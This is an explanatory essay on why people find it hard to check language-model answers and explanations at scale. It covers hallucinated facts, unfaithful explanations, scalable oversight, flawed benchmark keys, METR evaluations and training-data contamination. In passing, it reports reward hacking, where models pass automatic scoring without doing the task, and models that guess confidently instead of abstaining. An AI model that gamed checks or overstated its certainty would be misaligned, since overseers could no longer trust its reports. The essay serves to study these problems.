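# Why humans find it hard to verify large language model answers and explanations at scale

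## What it means to check an answer or an explanation

Large language models are computer programs that answer questions, write software and draft documents. They make mistakes, and users do most of the work of finding those mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that instructions to double-check the output appear in industry guidelines, policy recommendations and on-screen messages, but that users have almost no effective way to do so.

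Verification means using evidence other than the model's own assurance to establish that an answer is correct or an explanation is accurate. The checker is the person who decides whether to accept the model's output. The ground truth is the correct answer, which has to come from a source other than the model.

### How a model produces text

Developers build a model from a very large body of writing, the training data. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares the main stage, pretraining, to autocomplete. An artificial neural network takes in a text one word at a time and assigns probabilities to the words that might come next. Training then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word more probable in similar contexts. The model actually works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words;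 OpenAI puts 100 tokens at about 75 English words. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large openly available model, lists 33 trillion training tokens and 1.6 trillion parameters. If all the training text were English, it would be about 25 trillion words. After pretraining, developers adjust the model further with sample answers and people's ratings, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it.

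Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, and a false sentence can match as well as a true one. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an openly available model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

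Such errors would occur even if every sentence in the training data were true, and the argument for this is short enough to follow. Take a pool of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible falsehoods picked at random. Use the model to sort the pool, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Call the share that ends up on the wrong side *m*. Kalai and colleagues prove that when the same model generates text,

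error rate ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V*/*E* is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and *δ* measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which is usually little after pretraining. For birthdays *V*/*E* is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a date never appeared in the training data, no pattern separates it from the other 364. The sorting is then hardly better than a coin toss, *m* approaches one half, and the error rate approaches 1. A model could escape by always outputting "I don't know", but it would then be a very poor model of language. A related result covers rare facts: if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

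Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore end up with models that guess. The guesses also tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when the honest reply would have been "sometime in autumn." So the checker may see the same confidently stated date whether or not the training data contained it.

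### Correct answers and faithful explanations

Models also give reasons for their answers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. Both properties are separate from whether the answer is correct.

Suppose a bank refuses every applicant whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of monthly income. One applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,800 on debts. That is 45%, so the correct decision is to refuse. The bank asks a model for a decision and a reason. All four combinations can occur:

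| Model's decision | Model's explanation | What actually produced the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Debt payments are 45% of income | The ratio of debt to income | Correct, faithful |
| Refuse | Debt payments are 45% of income | The applicant's postcode | Correct, unfaithful |
| Approve | Debt payments are 20% of income | The ratio, with $1,800 misread as $800 | Wrong, faithful |
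| Approve | Debt payments are 20% of income | The name of a well-known employer | Wrong, unfaithful |

A loan officer with the file and a calculator can check in a minute whether a model's refusal is right, but cannot tell from the model's text whether the ratio or the postcode produced it, because the output is identical in both cases. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

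For a single question with a good independent check, an unfaithful explanation matters little if the decision was right. The calculation in the explanation is still sound, and the officer can rely on it. Unfaithfulness matters a great deal once the bank uses the model on the next thousand applicants, since a model that responds to postcodes will refuse someone from the same street whose debts are 20% of income. A faithful explanation is useful even when the decision is wrong, as in the table's third row, where it leads the officer straight to the misread figure.

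Reading an explanation carefully does little to establish that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge this at all by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. They worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend,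 along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model made the prediction.

Explanations of language models are either self-explanations, which are the model's own accounts in ordinary language of why it gave an answer, or internal explanations, which draw on measurements of the model's parameters or activity. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way self-explanations are produced nearly guarantees that they are plausible. Training on human ratings may even make them less faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem because nobody can observe the decision process directly, and the indirect tests researchers use can give different results for different tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had anticipated this problem. Any explanation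 short enough to read leaves something out, so they proposed asking how faithful it is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

### Three ways to check

A checker can redo the work, compare the answer with independent evidence, or rely on a proxy, which is a sign that is easier to check and usually accompanies correctness.

Checking an answer by redoing the work suits questions that are quick to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked a model ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got 2 or 3 every time, though anyone can count the single D. Redoing a longer task takes roughly as much work as doing it without the model, which removes most of the reason for using one, and the checker needs the skill to do the task. Redoing also misses correlated errors, the mistakes that model and checker tend to make on the same items. If the $1,800 on the loan form is badly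 printed, the model and the officer may both read it as $800. The officer's own calculation also doesn't show how the model reached its decision.

Reasoning alone can't confirm a stranger's birthday, so the checker needs independent evidence, such as a record. Such evidence takes time to find and read. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked participants questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and allowed them five minutes. Without help, one of the five participants got 89% right, and the other four got 49%. The evidence can also be wrong, or less independent than it looks. Bowman and colleagues observe that models have absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, including a great deal of outdated and debunked work. A web page that agrees with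 the model may simply repeat the same debunked study. For an explanation, independent evidence has to be about the model itself. The bank, for example, could change the postcode on the form, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

When neither of these is practical, people use proxies. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The real standard is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that after every cleaning, so the robot's designers check only for visible dirt, and the robot can pass by sweeping the mess under the rug.

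The most common proxies for checking a language model's answer are confidence, style, a passed test and a track record. The example of the three birthdays shows that a model can be confident and wrong. Some of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues review found that users took fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a signal of accuracy. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents (systems in which a model carries out many steps by itself) assumed that code was correct once it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single functions. They also treated the agent's stated plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. A unit test covers only the cases its author thought of. A track record shows how well a model does on average, which doesn't establish that a particular answer is right. A model that got 97 of the last 100 loan files right may still fail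 on the first applicant who is paid in a foreign currency. Tests and track records are still evidence from outside the answer, whereas confidence and style come from the model and so don't count as verification under the definition above.

### Misses, false alarms and over-reliance

A checker can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people pick out a signal from noise. Here, the signal is an error. Suppose the bank's model produces 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. The officer examines 600 and, for lack of time, accepts the other 400 unread.

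| | Examined and accepted | Examined and rejected | Accepted unread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 18 (misses) | 42 (errors caught) | 40 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 513 | 27 (false alarms) | 360 | 900 |

A miss is an error that the checker examined and accepted. The officer missed 18 of the 60 errors examined, a miss rate of 30%. A false alarm is a correct decision that the checker rejected. The officer rejected 27 of the 540 correct decisions examined, a false alarm rate of 5%. Overall, the officer judged 92.5% of the 600 examined files correctly, but an officer who accepted every file would have scored 90% without catching any errors.

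Langer and colleagues distinguish a checker's sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject. Telling the officer to be more suspicious changes only the bias. Under the standard form of signal detection theory, which assumes normally distributed noise, an officer with the same sensitivity who became strict enough to catch 51 of the 60 errors would also reject about 69 correct decisions, up from 27. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct decisions, the officer needs better evidence or more skill.

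Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, whether or not anyone read it. The bank's total is 58, made up of the 18 misses and the 40 errors that nobody read. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, reserves the word "appropriate" for people who can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Someone who follows an accurate system on every item may get good results but is only complying with it. People also skip checks outside the bank example. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and did worse.

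Real output is harder to place in the table than a loan decision, because a page of advice can be right in most of its claims and wrong in one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this complicates counting over-reliance. The checker has to split the page into claims and judge each one, so the work grows with the number of claims.

### Four kinds of scale

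All of this gets harder with scale, which can mean several things. One is the difficulty of the task. A patient who asks a model about a drug interaction, for example, usually cannot redo the pharmacology. Another is the size of the training data, which makes it harder to trace an answer back to the text behind it. A third is the size of the model, which makes its internal workings harder to explain. Bowman wrote in 2023 that models had hundreds of billions of connections between their artificial neurons, too many for any precise account of their behaviour to be intelligible to a human. Moonshot AI's release page for Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters.

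The fourth difficulty is the volume of output, because even a skilled checker with an easy task can run out of time. If the bank's model produced 10,000 decisions with the same error rate and the officer still had time for 600, the officer would still miss 18 errors in the decisions they read, but the number of errors in unread decisions would rise from 40 to 940. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that already generate intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

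Amodei and colleagues introduced the term scalable oversight in 2016 for the problem of ensuring safe behaviour when limited resources let people apply the true standard only occasionally. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues shifted the emphasis from resources to ability, defining scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents both definitions and reports progress in limited scenarios. It finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production, and no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

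## Tasks that are as hard to check as to do

Some hard tasks are easy to check. A difficult Sudoku may take half an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two by confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. Similarly, a person looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try dividing by each prime number in turn and would succeed on the 23rd, which is 83, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication. In both cases, the checker does not need to know how the model found its answer or be able to find it unaided.

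A small change to a claim can make it much harder to check. Checking a model's solution to a Sudoku is easier than solving the puzzle. But to check a further claim that the solution is the only one, a person has to rule out every other way of filling the grid, which takes at least as much work as solving it.

### What makes checking expensive

A completed Sudoku is easy to check because the answer is short, anyone can apply the exact criterion for correctness, and the checker learns the result at once. Much of the work people give to language models lacks at least one of these advantages.

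Often the person checking an answer lacks the expertise to do so. Suppose a homeowner asks a model whether a steel beam of a certain size will carry a new upper floor. The question has a definite answer, and a structural engineer could check the model's calculation in perhaps an hour. To check it, the homeowner would have to learn how loads and spans work or pay an engineer.

Length also makes output harder to check. A company can test a 10,000-line payroll program by running it on last month's hours and comparing the results with what staff were actually paid. But if the program mishandles people who change jobs in the middle of a month, the comparison reveals this only if someone did so last month. Otherwise somebody has to find the mistake by reading the code. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a theoretical model of the human effort that AI-assisted work requires, Liang (2026) assumes that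 a checker must inspect at least some fixed fraction of the output. Under this assumption, twice as much output means twice as much checking. A more reliable system lets the checker inspect a smaller fraction, but the work still grows with length. Liang's simulations build in this assumption, so they don't test it, and Liang accepts that it fails where a computer can do the checking, as with automated tests and formal proofs.

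Someone checking a forecast has to wait for the outcome. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a supplier will go bankrupt within five years. If the supplier survives, that doesn't show the forecast was bad, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. The checker would need the outcomes of roughly 100 such forecasts to begin to tell a true rate of 60% from one of 70%. At a true rate of 60%, about 60 of the events would happen, give or take 5. Strategic advice is even harder to check, because a company that follows a model's advice to enter a market never sees what would have happened if it had stayed out.

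How hard an answer is to check also depends on what comes with it. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out parts of scientific research by themselves, most of them built on language models. The developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but they had released the random starting values or execution logs that an outsider would need to reproduce a run for only 38%. Only 38% of the systems had any reported method for checking that a result was new, though this figure is less reliable because the survey's coders agreed less often about novelty than about released files.

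Ding and colleagues contrast these systems with AlphaTensor, which searched for faster ways to multiply matrices and accepted only algebraically valid candidates. Anyone can check such a result by multiplying it out. Physical experiments fall between the two, because they provide evidence from outside the model but somebody still has to interpret the measurements. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other researchers later questioned how its developers had identified them.

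### The arithmetic of long arguments

Long answers take more time to check, and they also give the checker more chances to go wrong. Suppose a model supports its answer with a 40-step argument, and a checker judges each step correctly 98% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all 40 right is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

To raise that chance to 90%, the checker would have to judge 99.74% of steps correctly, which means one mistake in about 380 steps instead of one in 50.

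Liang applies the same formula to the work itself. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without error only 36.6% of the time. A person would have to check in every 22 steps for each stretch of work to have an 80% chance of being free of errors, or every 223 steps if the agent got each step right 99.9% of the time.

The 45% figure is the chance that the checker makes no mistakes at all, so it understates the chance of catching a particular error. If the argument contains one wrong step, and the checker is as good at judging wrong steps as correct ones, the checker misses the error only 2% of the time. Most of the checker's mistakes would be false alarms, with an average of 0.8 across the 39 correct steps, and a second look may clear those up. Some arguments also lead to a conclusion that the checker can test directly. For example, a checker can confirm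 that 83 × 97 is 8,051 without following the search for 83.

The calculation also assumes that all the steps are equally hard and that a checker who misjudges one step is no more likely to misjudge another. Real arguments and real checkers seldom fit either assumption. All the cases below have the same 98% average:

| How the 98% average comes about | Chance of judging all 40 steps correctly |
|---|---|
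| Every checker is 98% accurate on every step | 45% |
| Half the checkers never make a mistake, and the rest are 96% accurate on every step | 60% |
| The checker is always right on 38 steps and 60% accurate on the other two | 36% |
| The checker is always right on 39 steps and 20% accurate on the other one | 20% |

The last case is extreme, but many mathematical and legal arguments somewhat resemble it, with a long series of routine steps and one difficult one. Like the checker, the model is probably most likely to go wrong at the difficult step. If it does, this checker will miss the error 80% of the time, despite judging 98% of steps correctly on average. A second checker who finds the same step hard helps little. A checker who judges only the written steps can also miss an omitted one, such as an unstated assumption.

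### Questions that a web search doesn't settle

In 2023 Rein and colleagues built GPQA, a set of questions meant to be too hard for a non-specialist to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Highly skilled people from outside the field averaged more than 30 minutes per question, with unrestricted access to the web, and got 34% right. Guessing would have got 25%, so if they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to only about 12% of the questions. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after adjusting for mistakes the experts identified in retrospect.

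Models have since improved a great deal. Researchers usually test them on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 39%. In November 2025, Google reported about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro.

A layperson who checks a far more accurate model by answering the questions independently learns almost nothing about which of its answers are wrong. Suppose the model answers 92 of 100 four-option questions correctly. The layperson gets 34% right, regardless of whether the model is right, and spreads the wrong answers evenly over the other three options. The layperson will then disagree with about 61 of the model's 92 correct answers and 6 of its 8 wrong ones. The model is therefore wrong in about 9% of the disagreements, compared with 8% of all the questions.

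GPQA's participants, however, had to find the answers themselves, without a model's explanation. An explanation may lead a checker to a source that shows whether the answer is right, but it may also persuade the checker to accept a wrong answer.

### When the answer key is wrong

Specialists can also have trouble establishing the correct answers. Developers often compare their best models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. After independent audits found ambiguous questions and wrong official answers, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*.

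The team, based at Alibaba, had outside specialists assess each item's question, official answer and official worked solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the official one to find items on which people and models strongly disagreed. In-house experts then weighed this evidence and kept an item unchanged only if its question and answer both looked sound. Just 668 items, or 27%, passed.

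Next, two independent groups of specialists proposed repairs to the items that looked fixable, and the in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689, or 28%, remained unsettled, in some cases because experts disagreed or an answer depended on unusual assumptions.

These figures don't mean that 73% of the official answers were wrong, because some items had faults only in the notation or the worked solution, and about half the official answers to the items that failed the first stage were valid. Among the mathematics items that failed, the reviewers judged 60% of the official answers valid and 37% wrong, which left few in doubt. But in physics, engineering and the humanities, they were uncertain about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of such answers. Some of this uncertainty reflects the team's caution, since it left items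 unsettled in fields where it had no reliable way to resolve disputes.

One of the corrections shows how hard it can be to say what the right answer is. In the technique concerned, one model drafts text quickly and another accepts or rejects each token. The question was what share of tokens the second model would accept if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than 100%, because the two jobs use different hardware routines, which round numbers slightly differently. The revised answer is exactly 100%, because in theory the two sets of probabilities are identical. The reviewers had to decide whether the question was about real machines, for which the original answer is defensible, or about the algorithm, for which the revised answer is right.

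On the corrected exam, models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on the items whose question or answer the team had changed. On those items its calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. So some of the confident answers that the old key had marked wrong were probably correct.

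The higher scores don't prove that every correction was right. Zhai and colleagues left the final decisions to human experts, but they had used models' answers to find suspect items and help repair them. If the models and the experts shared a mistake, the new key would contain it and the models' scores would still go up. When a model's answer to a question at this level doesn't match the official one, either may be wrong, and it can take a team of specialists to find out which.

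### Tasks without an answer key

Many tasks have no official answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has had to deal with this as models have improved. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks in its earlier collection came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR chose tasks that were self-contained and clearly specified, so that a program could score the results.

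Models began to outgrow that collection. The version METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or longer, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new collection with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of task models can complete is still doubling about every 3.6 months on work with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

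It is hard even to establish how difficult tasks this long are. The human times in the new collection are mostly estimates, as Faisal points out. METR had already used estimates for some of its earlier tasks, including ones that no human tester had completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much this uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A model with a measured horizon of 10 hours could then have a true horizon between about 4 and 23 hours.

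Automatic scoring also needs human review, because a model can sometimes earn a passing score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts, and several people then review them. A full evaluation involves about 1,000 attempts and takes at least one to two weeks.

Code can pass its tests without cheating and still be poor work. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers gave coding agents software tasks that people had already completed, then ran the original tests, which the agents had not seen, on the agents' code. They also picked one attempt per task at random and judged the submission as a whole. The agents did substantially worse when judged this way than on the tests. A score based on tests alone can therefore overstate how much of a model's work people would accept.

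People had to score some of the tasks in the November report. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. The ratings had still improved over a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

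Ratings like these are weaker evidence than a passed test. Researchers at another organisation might want different evaluations and rate the same designs differently, and nobody can be sure that an evaluation is good until people have used it for a while. METR also has only a few tasks of this sort, so it is hard to estimate how fast models are improving at them. Faisal reports that Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

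How easily a task can be checked also affects training. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results. According to Newsroom America, developers have more trouble using it for work such as choosing a new research direction, where nobody can say exactly what counts as success or the results take a long time to appear. Models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but people have less evidence of how well models do these tasks, which are the ones where people most need to check the output.

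OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on the real work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Faisal cites an estimate by Ramez Naam, an author and investor, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam estimated that the time horizon for real work at an 80% success rate was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this gap. It may show that models lack judgement, but real assignments also depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project, which METR deliberately leaves out of its tasks to make them fair to both people and models.

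## Training data too large to search, and citations as a substitute

When a question has no answer key, a checker can still ask where the model's answer came from. Most of what a model can state comes from its training data, so in principle someone could find the text behind each claim and judge whether its author was reliable. But nobody can read that much text, and most leading developers don't let outsiders see it.

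Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model, in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. At 75 words per 100 tokens, that is about 11.25 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 375,000 years to read them. This estimate is rough, because about 40% of the data is in languages other than English, where a word often takes more tokens. But even if the true figure were half as large, 1,000 readers would need almost two centuries.

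By the same method, the larger corpus behind DeepSeek-V4, at 33 trillion tokens, would take 825,000 working years. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes training the larger Apertus model on a further 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, and the smaller one on a further 4 trillion.

### What developers publish

Computers can search training data that is too large for people to read, but only if they have access to it. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually share only basic facts about their data, such as its size, its main sources and the date collection stopped. Developers of open-weight models publicly release the parameters but generally not the data. A few projects, including Apertus, release both.

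*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 of which concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model. IBM met all 34, so a commercial developer can disclose this information, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stricter criteria and a different set of companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

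Open-weight developers have not become steadily more open either. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the same indicators to 41 releases with downloadable parameters. Of these, 37 met the criterion for stating the size of the training data, but only three met the criterion for its mix of subjects and two for its mix of languages. The report on Meta's first Llama model named its data sources and gave the share of each, but later Llama reports gave only broader categories. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the score fell in 11 and rose in six.

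European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found only five of these summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. The rule had applied since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026, and older models have until August 2027. Even a complete summary would be of limited use to someone checking an answer, because the law asks for a broad description of the sources, which doesn't let a checker look up a particular sentence in the training data.

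### Copied, inferred or invented

Suppose a nurse asks a model for the highest safe dose of a drug for a patient with weak kidneys, and the model gives a figure. The model may have copied the figure from a hospital guideline, inferred it from the normal dose and a general rule about kidney function, or invented a number that looks like a dose, as the model in Kalai and colleagues' test invented birthdays. The nurse can't tell which from the number alone, even though a copied figure is as reliable as the guideline, an inferred one is as reliable as the reasoning, and an invented one has no basis.

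Even if the nurse knew that the model had copied the figure, it could have come from a current guideline, a withdrawn one or a forum post. *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) contrasts this with a search engine, which returns separate pages with visible origins. A model blends its training material into one confident piece of prose, so readers lose the clues they would normally use to judge a source, such as the author, publisher and date.

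Hidden training data also makes a model's track record harder to interpret. A hospital might choose a model because it got 95% on a medical exam. If the exam questions and answers were in the training data, that score is weak evidence of how well the model will answer the hospital's own questions.

### Test questions in the training data

Researchers call this overlap contamination, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed its extent. The simplest kind is an exact copy of a test. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained separate models on data containing from 0 to 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Copies raised the scores, but the gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, because the models had memorised the solutions without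 getting better at mathematics.

Developers try to remove exact copies of test questions by deleting training text that shares a long run of words or characters with one. A reworded question gets past such a filter. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They could do so because the model's developers had released the whole training mix of about 6 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

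Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the item would be enough to solve the question, even if the wording is different. For example, one test question requires a function that turns a nested list into a flat one. The training data contained a function that did the same thing with different names and a different method.

To find such pairs, the researchers took all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They converted the texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together when the texts have similar content. For each test question, they took the closest 0.1% of training items and used one of Google's Gemini models to check up to 100 of them from each dataset for matches. They labelled 190 pairs by hand to test the model's accuracy. The model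 identified at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the unrelated ones, but it missed up to 30% of the pairs in which one task contained the other.

Researchers found at least one duplicate in the training data for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test based on programming competitions, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The best of the filters that developers had published removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and none removed as much as 1% of the MBPP duplicates. One of Olmo 3's later training sets also contained exact copies of about half the questions in a logic test that its developers used to report results. The developers have since corrected this.

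To test whether duplicates affect scores, the researchers also trained three small models, each on 10,000 ordinary examples. They then repeated the training with 500 examples replaced by reworded questions from one half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. The models trained on the reworded questions scored about 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half of the test, which they had not seen in training. They had apparently learned to answer MuSR questions in particular, because Olmo 3 did no better on a related test of detective stories.

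This experiment has weaknesses. Olmo 3 scored near chance on the detective stories, so that test could hardly have shown an improvement, and part of its gain on MuSR came from the cleanly trained model getting worse. The researchers also based the number of duplicates on the rate they had found for MBPP. MBPP's basic exercises, such as flattening a list, are common in programming material, so harder tests may have far fewer near-copies. MuSR had none in the data they searched.

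When a model's training data is secret, researchers have to look for signs of contamination in its output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a November 2026 test of four models that had only been pretrained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, including a spelling mistake in one case. It reproduced both the question and the official answer word for word for 96% of the items in HumanEval, a programming test, and 35% of those in GPQA, the science test designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. A comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of GPQA.

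Marking every reproduced item as wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 tests from 85 to 69 and moved it from first place among the four models to last. That correction is probably too harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of those items without having seen them. But a model that doesn't reproduce a test may still have trained on it. Apertus's developers used a training method that suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages the model had trained on 128 times. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination. A checker who can't see the training data therefore can't rule out contamination.

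### Searching for matching text

When the data is public, a computer can search it for the text an answer draws on. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool, *OLMoTrace*, that does this for earlier OLMo models, whose training data contains about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning all of it for every answer would take far too long, so they indexed it in advance. The index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. A computer can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes a few dozen steps instead of trillions.

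OLMoTrace processes an answer in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or include part of a word.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. To rank them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and prefers the lowest results, which favours long stretches and rare words.
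3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch, picking at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and also passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer, then highlights the stretches with the most relevant documents.

In a trial on 98 conversations with an average answer of 458 tokens, the first three steps took about 4.5 seconds.

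A match proves that those words were in the training data, and it can also lead a checker to real evidence. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The user can open a matching document, find the address of the original web page and decide whether to trust that page.

A match doesn't prove that the model learned the words from that document, or that it copied them at all, since a model can also produce a common phrase without copying it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matched documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. Many of the documents aren't closely related to the answer. An expert rated the relevance of the top five for each conversation on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.43, though the developers later adjusted the tool to improve relevance.

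Matching fragments can also combine into a claim that no document makes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) works through an answer about the singer Celine Dion. One matching fragment is "Her career took off when she won the 1988", and the next begins "Eurovision Song Contest with the song". The first doesn't name Dion and could have come from a page about a tennis player. Because the tool always looks for the longest match, the break after "1988" means the data doesn't contain the whole sentence. Dion did win that contest, but a false sentence could produce the same pattern of matches.

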